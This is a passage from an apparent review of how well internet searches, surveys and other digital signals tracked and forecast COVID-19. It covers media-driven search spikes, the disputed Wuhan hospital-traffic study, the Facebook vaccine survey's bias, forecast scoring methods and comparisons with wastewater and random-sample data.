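Searches for drug names measure the media effect more directly, since a fever alone would not lead many people to look up hydroxychloroquine. *Search Interest in Alleged COVID-19 Treatments During the Pandemic* (Ricotta, Lawler and colleagues, 2026) compared searches for three drugs in each US state with the share of news articles that mentioned them. One unit of extra coverage, roughly a typical day's amount, was associated with 21% more same-day searches for hydroxychloroquine, 18% more for ivermectin and 13% more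 for remdesivir. The link from searches to coverage was much weaker. Some of the association may come from events that prompted both coverage and searches, such as a regulator's decision.

Coverage of one disease can also raise searches for others. *United States Influenza Search Patterns Since the Emergence of COVID-19* cites research in which searches for asthma and chronic lung disease peaked in March 2020.

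### Rules and announcements

People also search to find out what they are allowed to do. Lampos and colleagues found that in four English-speaking countries during the first wave, searches about staying at home had a correlation of 0.61 with confirmed cases, and searches for "quarantine" 0.60, compared with 0.49 for searches about loss of smell. Governments were imposing rules as cases rose, so searches about rules fitted the wave well. A model that relied on these searches would overestimate an epidemic if a government acted early, and miss a later wave that brought no new rules.

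Velichko and Mahmoud (2026), in *Asymmetric Bidirectional Predictive Dynamics in Google Search and COVID-19 Time Series*, tested whether searches for "lockdown" help to predict policy. They forecast an index of how strict US measures were from its own past values, and found that adding the searches made forecasts 1 to 14 days ahead more accurate. Such searches therefore carry information about policy as well as, or instead of, infections.

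Announcements also make a fall in searches harder to interpret. Lampos and colleagues attributed the steep drop in their symptom score after distancing measures began to those measures. But preventing an infection only reduces symptom searches from the time the person would have fallen ill, typically about five days later. A fall within a day or two must have another cause, such as people at home searching more for other things, which lowers the share of symptom searches. The published score is a seven-day average, so a sudden drop looks like a week-long decline.

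### The summer wave that searches missed

People who lost their sense of smell in March 2020 had good reason to look it up, but by the summer many already knew it was a symptom of COVID-19. If 40% of 1,000 sick people search in one wave and only 10% of 3,000 do in a later one, at one search each, searches fall from 400 to 300 even though three times as many people are ill.

Asseo, Fierro and colleagues (2020), in *Tracking COVID-19 using taste and smell loss Google searches*, found a pattern consistent with this. They compared searches with new cases per million across Italian regions and US states. In the best weeks, the correlation for smell loss was 0.97 in Italy (11 to 17 March) and 0.74 in the United States (1 to 7 April). Searches for hearing loss and sight loss, which are not symptoms of COVID-19, correlated poorly throughout. In the weeks they examined in May and August, the correlations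 for smell and taste loss were either low or very uncertain.

Asseo and colleagues then calculated the correlation for each country using a moving 31-day window. It declined gradually in Italy and fluctuated widely in the United States, where searches did not reflect the second wave, which began in mid-June and peaked on 17 July. They concluded that symptom searches are not reliable for monitoring the pandemic.

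Loss of novelty is probably only part of the explanation. Searches for smell loss had a correlation of 0.50 with news coverage of the symptom in the United States, compared with 0.17 in Italy. News may have inflated the American spring peak so much that a real rise in July looked small beside it.

In some other countries, interest in the disease rose and fell before infections did. Sato, Mano and colleagues (2021) showed in *Need of care in interpreting Google Trends-based COVID-19 infodemiological study results* that searches for "COVID" surged in India and South Africa at about the same time as elsewhere, although these two countries had their first waves later. In Pakistan, according to *Digital Information Seeking and Sharing Behavior During the First Wave* (2022), the correlation between searches for the disease and daily infections was only 0.27, and people searched little even at the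 peak.

One remedy is to track symptoms that the media rarely mention. *Google Searches and COVID-19 Cases in Saudi Arabia* (2020) reports that searches for cough and sore throat peaked with the news in March and matched cases weakly, while searches for loss of smell, loss of taste and diarrhoea matched them better. But in the United States, where loss of smell was widely reported, *Predicting COVID-19 Incidence Using Anosmia and Other COVID-19 Symptomatology* found that searches for it had a correlation of 0.52 with cases, compared with 0.74 for other symptoms. Searches for a symptom may therefore track cases in one country but not in another, or stop tracking them once the media cover that symptom.

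### Why smell searches can be unreliable and still help

Many early studies simply correlated searches with cases. Sato and colleagues tested how well such correlations hold up under stricter methods, using weekly data up to October 2020 for 54 English keywords in eight countries and 60 Japanese ones in Japan. They removed trends and seasonal patterns, ran Granger tests and corrected for the number of keywords tested. The median number of keywords linked to cases fell from 33 to 10.

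The drop was largest in India, where 53 of the 54 keywords had a significant rank correlation with cases, although the list included "hair loss", "loss of hair" and "bald". Only "loss of smell" passed the stricter test there, and it was the only keyword to pass in all nine countries.

In Japan the team also adjusted for the number of articles that mentioned the symptom each week. The link between smell searches and later cases was then no longer statistically significant (p = 0.26). Illness may still have played a part. Journalists write more about loss of smell when more people have it, so adjusting for news coverage may also remove the effect of illness. Lampos and colleagues' correction for news has the same weakness.

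Studies covering longer periods were more favourable to search data. Toomre, Kandula and Shaman (2023), in *Longitudinal Association of COVID-19 Hospitalization and Death with Online Search*, found that searches for loss of smell or taste preceded hospital admissions and deaths over several years. Using data from January 2020 to May 2023, Velichko and Mahmoud found that adding "loss of smell" searches to past case counts cut the average error of US case forecasts 1 to 14 days ahead by about 9.9%.

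Velichko and Mahmoud describe two routes that could explain the conflicting results. In one, infected people lose their sense of smell and search online before they are tested and counted, so searches rise before cases. In the other, rising cases lead to news stories, which prompt healthy people to search, so searches rise after cases. The mix of the two changes from month to month, which would make the correlation between searches and cases in a 31-day window swing as Asseo and colleagues saw.

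The studies also differ in what they tested. Asseo and colleagues tested whether searches alone follow cases, but searches can improve a forecast just by adding information to past case counts. Suppose past cases predict next week's figure with a typical error of 20%, and searches with an error of 40%. If the errors are unrelated, a blend that gives searches a fifth of the weight has a typical error of about 18%. Adding searches cuts the error by about a tenth, which is close to the gain that Velichko and Mahmoud measured.

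That gain may not carry over to a real forecasting system. Velichko and Mahmoud trained decision trees on case levels instead of changes, so the forecasts could not exceed past highs. They compared these forecasts only with those from the same trees trained without search data. They also used case figures archived in 2024, after years of corrections.

### Home tests and vaccines

Home tests changed both the number of reported cases and the number of searches. Suppose 1,000 people fall ill each week, 400 of them search and 300 test positive at a laboratory. If half of those 300 switch to home tests and do not report the results, the official count drops to 150 while searches stay at 400. A model trained on the earlier weeks would estimate 300 cases, twice the official count, and its apparent error would come entirely from the change in reporting. Home tests can also reduce searches, since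 someone with a positive result no longer needs to look up what a lost sense of smell means.

No study appears to have measured this directly. The nearest evidence comes from Velichko and Mahmoud, who used "covid test" searches to forecast the share of US tests that were positive from March 2020 to June 2022. Adding the searches made the forecasts slightly less accurate on average. Shishkin's team had found that the same term was the best predictor of reported cases. Both results make sense if these searches mainly reflect how many people want a test, because more testing finds more cases but can also lower the share of tests that are positive.

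Vaccination adds searches from people who are not infected, because vaccines often cause a day or two of fever and tiredness. If a region vaccinates 50,000 people in a week, and a tenth of them get a fever, and a fifth of those look it up, they make 1,000 searches. That is as many as 2,500 infected people would make at the 40% rate used above. The "side effects of vaccine" alarm in the American county study shows that such searches can be badly misleading.

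### Looking back for an outbreak in Wuhan

A researcher who already knows that an epidemic happened can search old data for signs of it. In June 2020, Nsoesie, Rader and colleagues reported such signs from the late summer and autumn of 2019, months before the first known cases, in *Analysis of hospital traffic and search engine data in Wuhan China*. They counted cars in the car parks of six Wuhan hospitals on satellite images taken since January 2018, and collected Baidu searches for "cough" and "diarrhea". The smoothed car count rose steeply from August 2019, as did searches for "diarrhea", which had not risen in earlier flu seasons.

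Nsoesie and colleagues said that they could not confirm a link to the virus and that people may search for a symptom for many reasons. They still presented the data as support for the idea that the virus was already circulating. The preprint received wide media coverage before peer review.

Chen, Du and colleagues, in *Comment on “Analysis of hospital traffic and search engine data in Wuhan”*, could not reproduce the diarrhoea result. Searches for the two usual Chinese words for diarrhoea did not show the reported rise. When they asked, they learned that the original team had used a phrase meaning "symptom of diarrhea", which sounds odd to native speakers. Searches for this phrase had risen across China, not just in Wuhan. Searches for shortness of breath did not rise before January 2020. Diarrhoea was also a poor signal of COVID-19, since only 3.8% of Chinese patients in an early study had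 it, compared with 67.8% who had a cough.

The car counts were just as fragile. Each of the six hospitals had between 7 and 37 usable data points over more than two years, and one with 24 specialised in women and children. Nsoesie and colleagues drew their curve by local regression, which fits one stretch of the data at a time, and each stretch covered 40% of the data. When the critics shortened the stretches to 30%, two more peaks appeared, in late 2018 and mid-2019. When they lengthened them to 80%, the peak at the end of 2019 disappeared. The original curve also started to fall around 1 December 2019, more than seven weeks before the Wuhan lockdown, because smoothing spreads a sudden drop over the weeks before it.

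Checking many search terms can easily turn up a signal by chance. If each of 20 plausible terms independently has a 5% chance of an unusual rise in any given autumn, the chance that at least one rises is 64%. To illustrate this, the critics showed that American searches for "shortness of breath" had a correlation of 0.96 with COVID-19 deaths 28 days later, but deliberately drew no conclusion from it.

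Comparisons with other places or data are a better safeguard. Paul Digard, a virologist at the University of Edinburgh, told Britain's Science Media Centre that the study would have been more convincing with control cities outside Hubei. *Analysis of Collective Response* used movement data from Baidu Maps and found no abnormal number of hospital visits in Wuhan before December 2019.

The supposed outbreak would also have been hard for hospitals to overlook. If there had been enough infections in August to raise a large city's searches, and they had doubled only every two weeks, there would have been about 250 times as many by December. A few scattered early infections remain possible, but they would not have shown up in searches or car parks.

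The critics praised another study, which found that "SARS" spiked in posts on the messaging platform WeChat in the first three days of December 2019. It used a longer list of terms, but it was also retrospective, and the researchers knew when the outbreak had begun.

### People who leave no trace

Search and survey data miss some people altogether. Astley and colleagues compared respondents to the global Facebook survey with census figures. Before weighting, in the median country, women over 54 were under-represented by 5.7 percentage points and men over 54 by 3.2 points, while men aged 35 to 54 were over-represented by 4.4 points. The questionnaire was offered in 56 languages, which left out about 5% of Facebook's users worldwide. Weighting by age and sex can't correct for a missing language group, whose members may live in different places and catch the virus at different times.

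Search data leave out people without internet access. Nsoesie and colleagues reported that about 71% of people in Wuhan were online at the end of 2017, roughly 15 percentage points above the national average. Lampos and colleagues suggested unequal internet access as one possible reason why South Africa's searches matched its cases poorly.

Leaving a group out of search or social media data has little effect on the estimated trend if infections in that group rise and fall with everyone else's. Otherwise, even the direction of the trend can be wrong. For example, if weekly infections fall from 600 to 480 among younger people and rise from 400 to 600 among older people, the total rises by 8%, but data from younger people alone would show a 20% fall.

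### Why 250,000 answers were worth about ten

The American Facebook survey showed that a very large sample does not solve this problem. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*, by Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, compared the survey's estimates of how many adults had received a first vaccine dose with official counts from January to May 2021. By the end of May, the survey's figure was 70% and the CDC's was 53%, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Vaccination surveys fell victim to big data paradox, Harvard researchers say* (2021). The survey received about 250,000 responses a week. A simple random sample of that size would have had a margin of error of about 0.2 percentage points, but the survey's actual error was 17 points.

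Bradley and colleagues explained the error with an identity that Xiao-Li Meng, one of the team, had published in 2018:

estimate − truth = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ

Here ρ is the correlation, across the whole population, between answering the survey and being vaccinated. It measures selection and averages zero across random samples. f is the share of the population that answers, so the middle term measures the quantity of data. The last term, σ, is the standard deviation of vaccination status, which is largest when half the population is vaccinated.

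With about 250 million adults and 250,000 answers, f is 0.001 and the middle term is √999, or about 31.6. With 53% vaccinated, σ is √(0.53 × 0.47), or about 0.50. An error of 0.17 therefore requires

ρ = 0.17 / (31.6 × 0.50) ≈ 0.011

A correlation of 0.011 is too small to see on any chart, but the middle term multiplies it by more than 30.

The effective sample size is the size of a simple random sample with the same typical error. For a random sample of n people, the typical error is σ / √n, so n = σ² / error² = 0.249 / 0.0289, or about 9. A statement published by Jesus College, Oxford, gave a figure of 10, and an earlier version of the paper gave 20.

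The middle term of the identity shrinks as f grows, but more data reduces the error only if ρ stays the same, and it usually does not. The survey's result is what would happen if vaccinated adults were about 2.1 times as likely to answer as unvaccinated ones. If Facebook had invited four times as many people, that ratio would have been the same, so the middle term would have halved, ρ would have doubled, and the error would have stayed at 17 points. The margin of error would have shrunk, making the wrong answer look more certain.

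Better weights would have removed some of the error, but probably not most of it. Adults who had not finished high school were under-represented by eight percentage points. Even if none of them had been vaccinated, correcting this gap alone would have lowered the estimate only from 70% to about 64%.

### When a trend survives a wrong level

Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021) replied for the survey's operators in *Big data, big problems*. They accepted that the survey overestimated vaccination, but argued that its purpose was to detect changes quickly and locally, which is possible if the bias stays constant or changes slowly.

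One model divides the population into two equal groups. People in the second group are half as likely to be vaccinated as those in the first and a quarter as likely to answer the survey. The first group therefore supplies 80% of the answers.

| Vaccinated in first group | Vaccinated in second group | True overall share | Survey estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 15% | 18% | 3 points |
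| 40% | 20% | 30% | 36% | 6 points |
| 80% | 40% | 60% | 72% | 12 points |

The error quadruples even though people's likelihood of answering has not changed. The survey's estimate is always 1.2 times the true value, so it shows relative growth correctly but overstates the rise in percentage points by a fifth. Bradley and colleagues objected that the survey exaggerated the speed of the vaccination campaign, and the model reproduces that error too. Both sides can therefore be right, depending on whether a user needs the growth rate or the number of people.

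The relative trend becomes unreliable when one group's likelihood of answering changes relative to the other's. If people in the second group become half as likely to answer as those in the first, instead of a quarter, the estimate in the last row drops from 72% to 67% while the true share stays at 60%.

Reinhart and Tibshirani also tested how well the survey ranked the states by vaccination rate. On 27 March 2021 its rank correlation with the CDC's figures was only 0.26, but most adults were not yet eligible and the states' rates were hard to tell apart. By early May the correlation had reached 0.8. In their simulations, a random sample would have needed nearly 4,000 people to do as well in March, and 15,000 to 20,000 by the summer. The effective sample size of about ten therefore applies to the survey's estimate of the national vaccination rate, not to every use of the survey.

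The evidence on trends over time is weaker. Within most states, the survey and the CDC figures had a rank correlation above 0.8. But the number of people vaccinated can only rise, so almost any survey whose estimates also rose would have had a high correlation.

They also noted that some of the 17 points may have come from untrue answers, which the identity cannot separate from selection. People may have been reluctant to admit they were unvaccinated. A smaller and more accurate poll, by Axios and Ipsos, let them say instead that a relative or someone else they knew had been vaccinated. Nobody had tested whether this wording made a difference.

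A symptom survey can still track the trend in illness if ill people's willingness to answer, relative to healthy people's, stays the same. This is plausible over a few weeks, because Facebook invited a random sample of users each day, whatever was in the news. Astley and colleagues found that the mix of ages and sexes among respondents was fairly stable in most countries through 2020, though not in Haiti. By contrast, people search on their own initiative, so a headline can quickly change who searches.

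## How the estimates scored against official statistics

Many studies reported estimates close to the official figures, which would make changes in who searches matter less. But a model can look accurate because researchers gave it data that were not yet available at the time, compared it with a weak baseline or tested it on only one wave. It can also match reported cases closely while infections move in another direction.

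### What a fair test needs

A fair test uses vintage data, meaning the figures as they stood on the forecast date, rather than the later corrected ones. *Can auxiliary indicators improve COVID-19 forecasting and hotspot prediction?* (McDonald, Bien and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from the hospital region around Charlotte, North Carolina. Reported cases there spiked in the autumn of 2020, and the spike stayed in the data until a correction on 19 October lowered it and also changed the figures for earlier days. Anyone forecasting on 18 October had to work with the uncorrected spike. A researcher who downloads the finished series a year later gets a cleaner curve, and probably a better score than was possible at the time.

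The sources also differ in how late their data arrive and how much they are revised. In 2020, insurance claims reached researchers three to five days late and kept changing for weeks as more claims came in. The Facebook survey was two days late and hardly changed afterwards. Case counts were only one day late, but health departments corrected them at unpredictable times. Testing on the final data therefore overstates the real-time accuracy of some signals more than others.

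The test also needs a simple baseline and several waves with quiet periods between them. Among the nowcasts, the blend of six estimates by Jahja and colleagues comes close to meeting these conditions, but its eight months of vintage data include only one winter. McDonald and colleagues, some of whom also worked on that nowcast, applied similar standards to forecasts.

### Scoring a range of outcomes

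Most pandemic forecasters published a range as well as a single number. The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected forecasts for the CDC, asked each team for a median and a set of intervals, such as one that should contain the true figure 95% of the time. The Hub compared these forecasts using the weighted interval score. *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (Bracher, Ray and colleagues, 2021) explains this score, in which lower is better. Each interval adds its width to the score, plus a penalty if the outcome falls outside it. The penalty grows with the size of the miss and is heavier for an interval that should almost always contain the outcome.

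For an interval from l to u that should contain the outcome y with probability 1 − α, the interval score is

IS = (u − l) + (2/α) × (distance from y to the nearest end of the interval)

The distance is zero if y lies inside. With K intervals and a median m, the weighted interval score is

WIS = [½ · |y − m| + Σ (αₖ/2) · ISₖ] / (K + ½)

Suppose a forecast has a median of 100 cases, a 50% interval from 80 to 130 and a 90% interval from 50 to 200, and 140 cases occur. The median is off by 40, and half of that is 20. The 50% interval is 50 wide and misses by 10, so its score is 50 + 4 × 10 = 90, and a quarter of that is 22.5. The 90% interval contains the outcome, so its score is its width, 150, and a twentieth of that is 7.5. These three numbers add up to 50, and dividing by 2.5 gives a final score of 20. The table compares this forecast with two others that have the same median.

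| Forecast | 50% interval | 90% interval | Score if 100 cases occur | Score if 140 cases occur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide range | 80–130 | 50–200 | 8 | 20 |
| Narrow range | 95–105 | 90–110 | 1.4 | 35.4 |
| Single number | none | none | 0 | 40 |

When the forecast is a single number, the score is the absolute error. A forecaster who narrows the range to look precise gains a little when the median is right and loses much more when it is wrong. Bracher and colleagues call such a score proper because forecasters do best, on average, by reporting what they believe.

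The weighted interval score also rewards the nearer forecast when every forecast misses badly. Bracher and colleagues compare two forecasts of a count that turns out to be 190, one centred on 60 and the other, slightly narrower, on 80. The second gets the better weighted interval score, but the first gets the better logarithmic score, an older measure that depends only on the probability assigned to the exact outcome. If the count is the number of hospital beds needed, the second forecast would have led to better preparation.

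### Two humps that match

Many early studies reported a much weaker result, the correlation between two curves after shifting one of them in time. Li, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Retrospective analysis of the possibility of predicting the COVID-19 outbreak*, found that searches and social media activity in China peaked 10 to 14 days before daily cases did. Their correlations with confirmed cases were highest at a shift of 8 to 12 days, and the maximum correlation for each series was above 0.89.

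A high correlation with case counts is easy to reach when the data cover only one wave, because almost any topic whose popularity rose and fell that season would also correlate strongly once the peaks were aligned. For example, if an epidemic follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 days and an unrelated burst of public interest follows one twice as wide, aligning their peaks gives a correlation of about 0.89 over 120 days.

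A search index may be truly related to cases and still not help predict them. Suppose cases in four successive weeks are 100, 200, 400 and 800, and a search index in the same weeks is 10, 20, 40 and 80. The index correlates perfectly with the next week's cases, but so does the current week's case count. McDonald and colleagues therefore asked whether a signal improves a forecast that already uses past cases.

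### 306 hospital regions

The study covers 306 US hospital referral regions, groups of counties whose residents mostly use the same hospitals. The smallest has about 125,000 people, and the one around Los Angeles has more than 10 million. On each day from 9 June to 31 December 2020, the team forecast the average daily case rate for a week ending 7 to 21 days later, which is a harder test than nowcasting.

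The plain model is autoregressive and uses the latest weekly average and those from one and two weeks earlier. The other models add the same three readings of one outside signal X:

q[Y(t+a)] = α + β₀Y(t) + β₁Y(t−7) + β₂Y(t−14) + γ₀X(t) + γ₁X(t−7) + γ₂X(t−14)

Y is the case rate, a is the number of days ahead and q is the quantile being predicted. The team fitted the equation separately for seven quantiles, from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile, to get a median and three intervals. It refitted the equation every day on the latest 21 days of data from all regions together, or 6,426 data points. With so much data and at most six readings per forecast, a lasso penalty did not generally help.

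The five signals were the ones Jahja and colleagues used, and three of them came from insurance claims. The flat baseline was the persistence baseline, with a range based on its recent errors.

*Supplementary Information for Can Auxiliary Indicators Improve COVID-19 Forecasting and Hotspot Prediction?* compares the plain model, retrained for whole states, with the Forecast Hub's entries. The model performed about as well as the best entries and beat the Hub's own combined forecast at the shorter horizons. Improving on this model is therefore more meaningful than improving on the weak baseline in Lampos's experiment on deaths.

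Averaged over all regions and dates, every model beat the flat baseline, by at most about 20%, and the advantage fell to about 10% at 21 days ahead. Most of the signals improved on the plain model, by between 2.5% and 10% in most regions, but in a few scattered regions the signals made forecasts markedly worse.

| Added signal | Effect on forecasts overall | Average effect when cases were rising |
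|---|---|---|
| Doctor visits with confirmed COVID-19 | Among the largest gains at short horizons | No gain |
| Doctor visits for COVID-like illness, Change Healthcare | Almost none | No gain |
| Doctor visits for COVID-like illness, other health systems | Among the largest gains at short horizons | No gain |
| Facebook survey, sick people in the community | Largest gain at long horizons | No gain |
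| Google searches for loss of smell or taste | Moderate gain | Gain |

The two measures of COVID-like illness should be nearly interchangeable, and they were with finalized data. With vintage data, meaning the figures available at the time, the Change Healthcare version lost its advantage because later revisions changed its first figures so much.

The team also predicted hotspots, meaning regions where cases rose by at least 25% from one week to the next. About 27% of region-days met this definition. Every signal improved these predictions overall, including the one that had not improved the forecasts. A hotspot prediction only has to rank likely hotspots above unlikely ones, so a volatile signal does less harm.

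### Random numbers in place of a signal

Gains this small could arise even if the signals carried no information about illness. Adding terms to a regression can shrink the weights on past cases, which makes forecasts steadier, and even a meaningless series might have this effect.

McDonald and colleagues tested whether the signals added information to past case figures. They replaced each region's three signal readings with three from a randomly chosen region and date, and left the past case figures unchanged. The fake signals had realistic values but no connection with the cases they were supposed to predict, and they brought essentially no improvement. The real signals therefore contained information that past cases lacked. Few other studies include such a check, although it takes little effort and would work with almost any model.

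Significance tests gave slightly more mixed results. The search and survey signals, and the doctor-visit signals from other health systems, passed a standard test of whether one set of forecasts beats another. One of the Change Healthcare signals failed, and the other passed under only one method of averaging. The team warned that the assumptions behind such tests do not really hold for an epidemic.

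### Rises and falls

The signals helped least ahead of a rise in cases, when a health department most needs help. The team sorted the forecasts by whether cases in a region were rising, flat or falling on the target date, counting growth of at least 25% in a week as rising and a drop of more than 20% as falling. The gains were largest in flat and falling periods. Google searches were the only signal that improved forecasts on average when cases were rising, though the survey also helped to predict hotspots.

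In falling periods, the signals reduced the models' errors, but every model still did worse than the flat baseline, which assumes that next week will look like this week. The plain model did worst, probably because it had learned its weights while cases were growing and then carried the growth forward. In rising periods, all the models beat the baseline comfortably, but their median forecasts were still usually too low. A forecast for New York City made on 15 October 2020 was typical, with the subsequent rise falling inside the 50% interval but well above the median.

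McDonald and colleagues measured how much the signals led cases in each region over 56 days. The link between a greater lead and better forecasts was strongest when cases were falling and weakest when they were rising. The signals also led cases less in rising periods. These results weaken the case for using the signals for early warning, and they agree with the county alarms, where searches gave weaker warnings than their reputation suggested.

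Sorting forecasts by the eventual outcome can also mislead, because a model that always leans high will look good in weeks that turned out to be rising, even if it raises false alarms the rest of the time. Google's gain doesn't seem to come from such a bias, since the average over all periods also improved.

### How much the Google result can bear

McDonald and colleagues gave Google's signal an advantage over the others by treating its data as available immediately. Google's symptoms dataset first appeared in early September 2020, so nobody could have used it during the first three months of the test, and it ran at least a week late through the rest of 2020. The researchers argued that the delay came from Google's publishing schedule and that searches themselves need no time to process. Their approach is a reasonable way to measure what search data could do, but health departments did not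 get the data that quickly. On 12 October, for example, a forecaster would have had Google's figures up to the 5th at best, while the test used those for the 12th.

The signal was also available for an average of only 105 of the 306 regions, because Google withheld values where searches were too few. The team filled the gaps with zeros, which marked those regions as small. Because the model used one set of weights for the whole country, some of the improvement could come from this information about size. The random-number test would not reveal this, because shuffling the values destroys the size information too. However, Google's separate scaling of each region's figures probably made the signal look worse than it was.

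At state level, the benefit of adding signals was generally less clear. Case counts for a whole state are less noisy, so the plain model already does well, leaving less room for improvement. Google searches were the only signal that clearly improved on the plain model at every horizon. This supports the result for rising periods, though it relies on the same favourable assumption about timing.

Repeating the analysis with finished data made the results look up to 10% better. For forecasts seven days ahead, every model's error was at least 8% larger with the figures available at the time than with finished data. That difference is about as large as the typical gain from a signal. If a study uses finished data, an improvement of a few percent may therefore come mostly from later corrections to the data, especially if the signal and its rival are revised by different amounts after publication.

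### Forecasts in later waves

McDonald's test ended before the Delta and Omicron variants arrived. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez, Cramer and colleagues, 2024) scored about 9.7 million case forecasts that teams submitted to the Forecast Hub from July 2020 to December 2021. Only 7 of 22 teams beat the flat baseline for states, and 11 beat it for the whole country.

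The 95% intervals were also too narrow. In the growth phases of the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves, they contained the reported count less than half the time. In the last case forecasts the CDC posted before it stopped publishing them in December 2021, the eventual counts fell outside the 95% interval for most places at every horizon.

Lopez and colleagues did not test search data, but they suggest that additional real-time data might improve forecasts. McDonald's results suggest that any improvement may be modest, because the added signals helped most when cases were flat or falling, while the Hub's forecasts performed worst when cases rose sharply.

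### What a systematic review could and couldn't add

McClymont, Lambert and colleagues (2024), in *Internet-based Surveillance Systems and Infectious Diseases Prediction*, reviewed studies from July 2013 to March 2024 that used online data to track influenza, dengue or COVID-19. They kept 39 of more than 900 studies, 17 of them about COVID-19. The methods ranged from simple correlations to neural networks and differed too much for the team to pool the results.

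The review concludes that the research consistently supports using internet data. But a count of favourable studies is weak evidence if most of them compared two curves from a single wave, and journals are less likely to publish studies of search terms that failed. A high score can also reflect little improvement over a simpler model. In one of the review's own examples, from the Australian state of Victoria, the same group's best forecasting model used weather and movement data and explained 94.8% of the variation in cases. A model using only past cases explained 94.2%, and the best model reduced the typical error by only about 3%.

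There is less evidence from social media than the number of papers suggests. *Social media*, a review of outbreak surveillance, notes that only 6 of 81 pandemic studies classed as surveillance through social media tried to track COVID-19 itself. The others mostly followed public attitudes and mental health.

### When reported cases are the wrong yardstick

All the scores so far measure agreement with reported figures. If free testing ends and the official count falls while infections hold steady, a signal that tracks infections will seem to overestimate cases. A signal that tracks interest in testing will fall with the count and score better, even though it is a worse guide to infections.

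In the United States, the use of home tests grew quickly during the first Omicron wave, from December 2021, and most of their results never reached a health department, as *Syndromic Surveillance Tracks COVID-19 Cases in University and County Settings* points out. Some federal powers to collect data expired with the public health emergency on 11 May 2023. England ended universal free testing on 1 April 2022. From then on, a search-based estimate that disagreed with the case count might have been the more accurate of the two.

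### Searches against a random sample

The best benchmark is a survey that tests or questions a random sample of people, whether or not they feel ill. In 2020, Lampos and colleagues used a partial substitute, swabs from family doctors' patients in England. A closer comparison came only after the emergency, when *Evaluating Google Trends as a proxy for symptom incidence* (Asplin, Fyles and colleagues, 2025) used the Winter COVID-19 Infection Study, in which 111,752 people from randomly chosen households answered questionnaires between November 2023 and March 2024.

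The survey asked who had symptoms in the past week, and the team needed to know when those symptoms began. If P(t) is the number of people with a symptom on day t, I(t) is the number who develop it that day and d is how many days it lasts, then

P(t) = I(t) + I(t−1) + … + I(t−d+1)

The team estimated d from the dates people gave and used it to calculate how many people in each age group fell ill each day. It then compared the growth rates with those in Google's symptoms dataset.

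| Symptom | Days by which searches trailed the survey | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Fever | 3 | 1 day ahead to 6 behind |
| Sore throat | 4 | 2 to 5 |
| Cough | 5 | 0 to 8 |
| Loss of smell | 9 | 3 to 13 |
| Shortness of breath | 12 | 5 to 16 |

The search and official curves had fairly similar shapes for most symptoms. With the time shift that gave the best match, the correlation between their growth rates was 0.81 for sore throat but only 0.25 for shortness of breath. The searches lagged, whereas most earlier studies had found that they led. Those studies compared searches with case reports, which can be so slow that searches come before them but still after the illness.

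Part of the delay may come from the calculation. Asplin and colleagues estimated that a fever lasts at least 9 days on average, whereas other sources put it between 1 and 5. Their estimate may be too long because participants gave a single start date for all their symptoms, and some had been unwell for months. By the equation above, if a symptom lasts d days, the people who have it on a given day fell ill about (d − 1)/2 days earlier on average. Assuming that a fever lasts 9 days when it lasts 4 would therefore move the survey's curve about two and a half days too early. That is most of the lag found for fever, but it would not explain the 9-day lag for loss of smell.

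Loss of smell peaked in late December with COVID-19. Fever peaked then and again in late January, with influenza, and the second peak in fever searches was about as high as the first. The survey's three oldest age groups had no second fever peak. The searches were closer to the fever pattern in children and people aged 35 to 44, so they probably gave little idea of the risk to the people most likely to need a hospital bed.

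This is good evidence that searches for symptoms track actual symptoms, at least for one winter after news coverage had shifted to other topics. It is weaker evidence that they track COVID-19, since most coughs that winter could have had other causes.

### Hospital admissions and calls for advice

Hospital admissions depend less on community testing than case counts do. Mellor, Overton and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the leading indicators of hospital admissions from COVID-19 across successive waves*, compared several signals with admissions at 121 English hospital trusts from October 2021 to August 2022, which included three Omicron waves and the end of free testing. Like Asplin's team, they worked mainly at the UK Health Security Agency.

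The researchers collected Google Trends figures for 84 search terms and grouped the terms by type, such as common, rare and severe symptoms. They also used enquiries to the 111 advice line, symptom reports from the ZOE app, home test results, and alerts and test reports from the National Health Service's contact-tracing app. They left out any source that would have reached officials more than a week late. This excluded the national infection survey, which followed admissions closely but was too slow and had too little data for a single trust.

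Searches and 111 enquiries moved ahead of hospital admissions by 5 to 20 days in most places, while the apps and home tests ranged from 7 days ahead to 7 days behind. Searches therefore did about as well as a service that records people asking for medical help. But their lead is hard to plan with because it varied so much between waves and between hospitals. If searches peak on 1 June, admissions might peak on 6 June or on 21 June.

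The method also favours the signals somewhat. Mellor and colleagues smoothed every series with a curve that uses later days as well as earlier ones, and they took each signal's lead to be the shift, up to 30 days, that gave the highest correlation. They also used Granger tests at each trust to check whether a signal added predictive information beyond past admissions, but they ran these tests on the same data they used to fit the equations. None of these analyses measured the accuracy of forecasts made in real time.

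Calls to health lines are not an independent check either. *Analysis of temporal trends in potential COVID-19 cases reported through NHS Pathways* found that enquiries to 111 and the emergency number 999 in the spring of 2020 were strongly associated with deaths 16 days later, but it warns that self-reported symptoms may be severely biased. Alarming news can prompt healthy people to call as easily as to search Google, so calls and searches may agree because both reflect the same worry.

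### What the sewers recorded

Wastewater is a useful check because infected people shed the virus whether or not they worry, search or take a test. Rain diluting the samples and laboratories changing their methods do cause errors, though.

In South Wales, Cuff, Dighe and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring SARS-CoV-2 Using Infoveillance, National Reporting Data, and Wastewater in Wales*, compared searches, reported cases and sewage from ten treatment plants between October 2020 and October 2021. These are the rank correlations:

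| Series | With reported cases | With virus in wastewater |
|---|---|---|
| Searches for "COVID symptoms" | 0.81 | 0.37 |
| Searches for "COVID test" | 0.53 | 0.36 |
| Reported cases | – | 0.43 |

The 0.81 in the first column measures agreement with the testing system, so it isn't enough on its own to show that symptom searches are an excellent proxy for the epidemic. The lower figures in the second column, which compares searches with sewage data, suggest another possibility. Searches and reported cases may have moved together because both depend on people paying attention, since someone who looks up the symptoms is also more likely to book a test. But noisy sewage data would also lower every figure in that column, and the plants served about 71% of the Welsh population, while the cases came from all of it.

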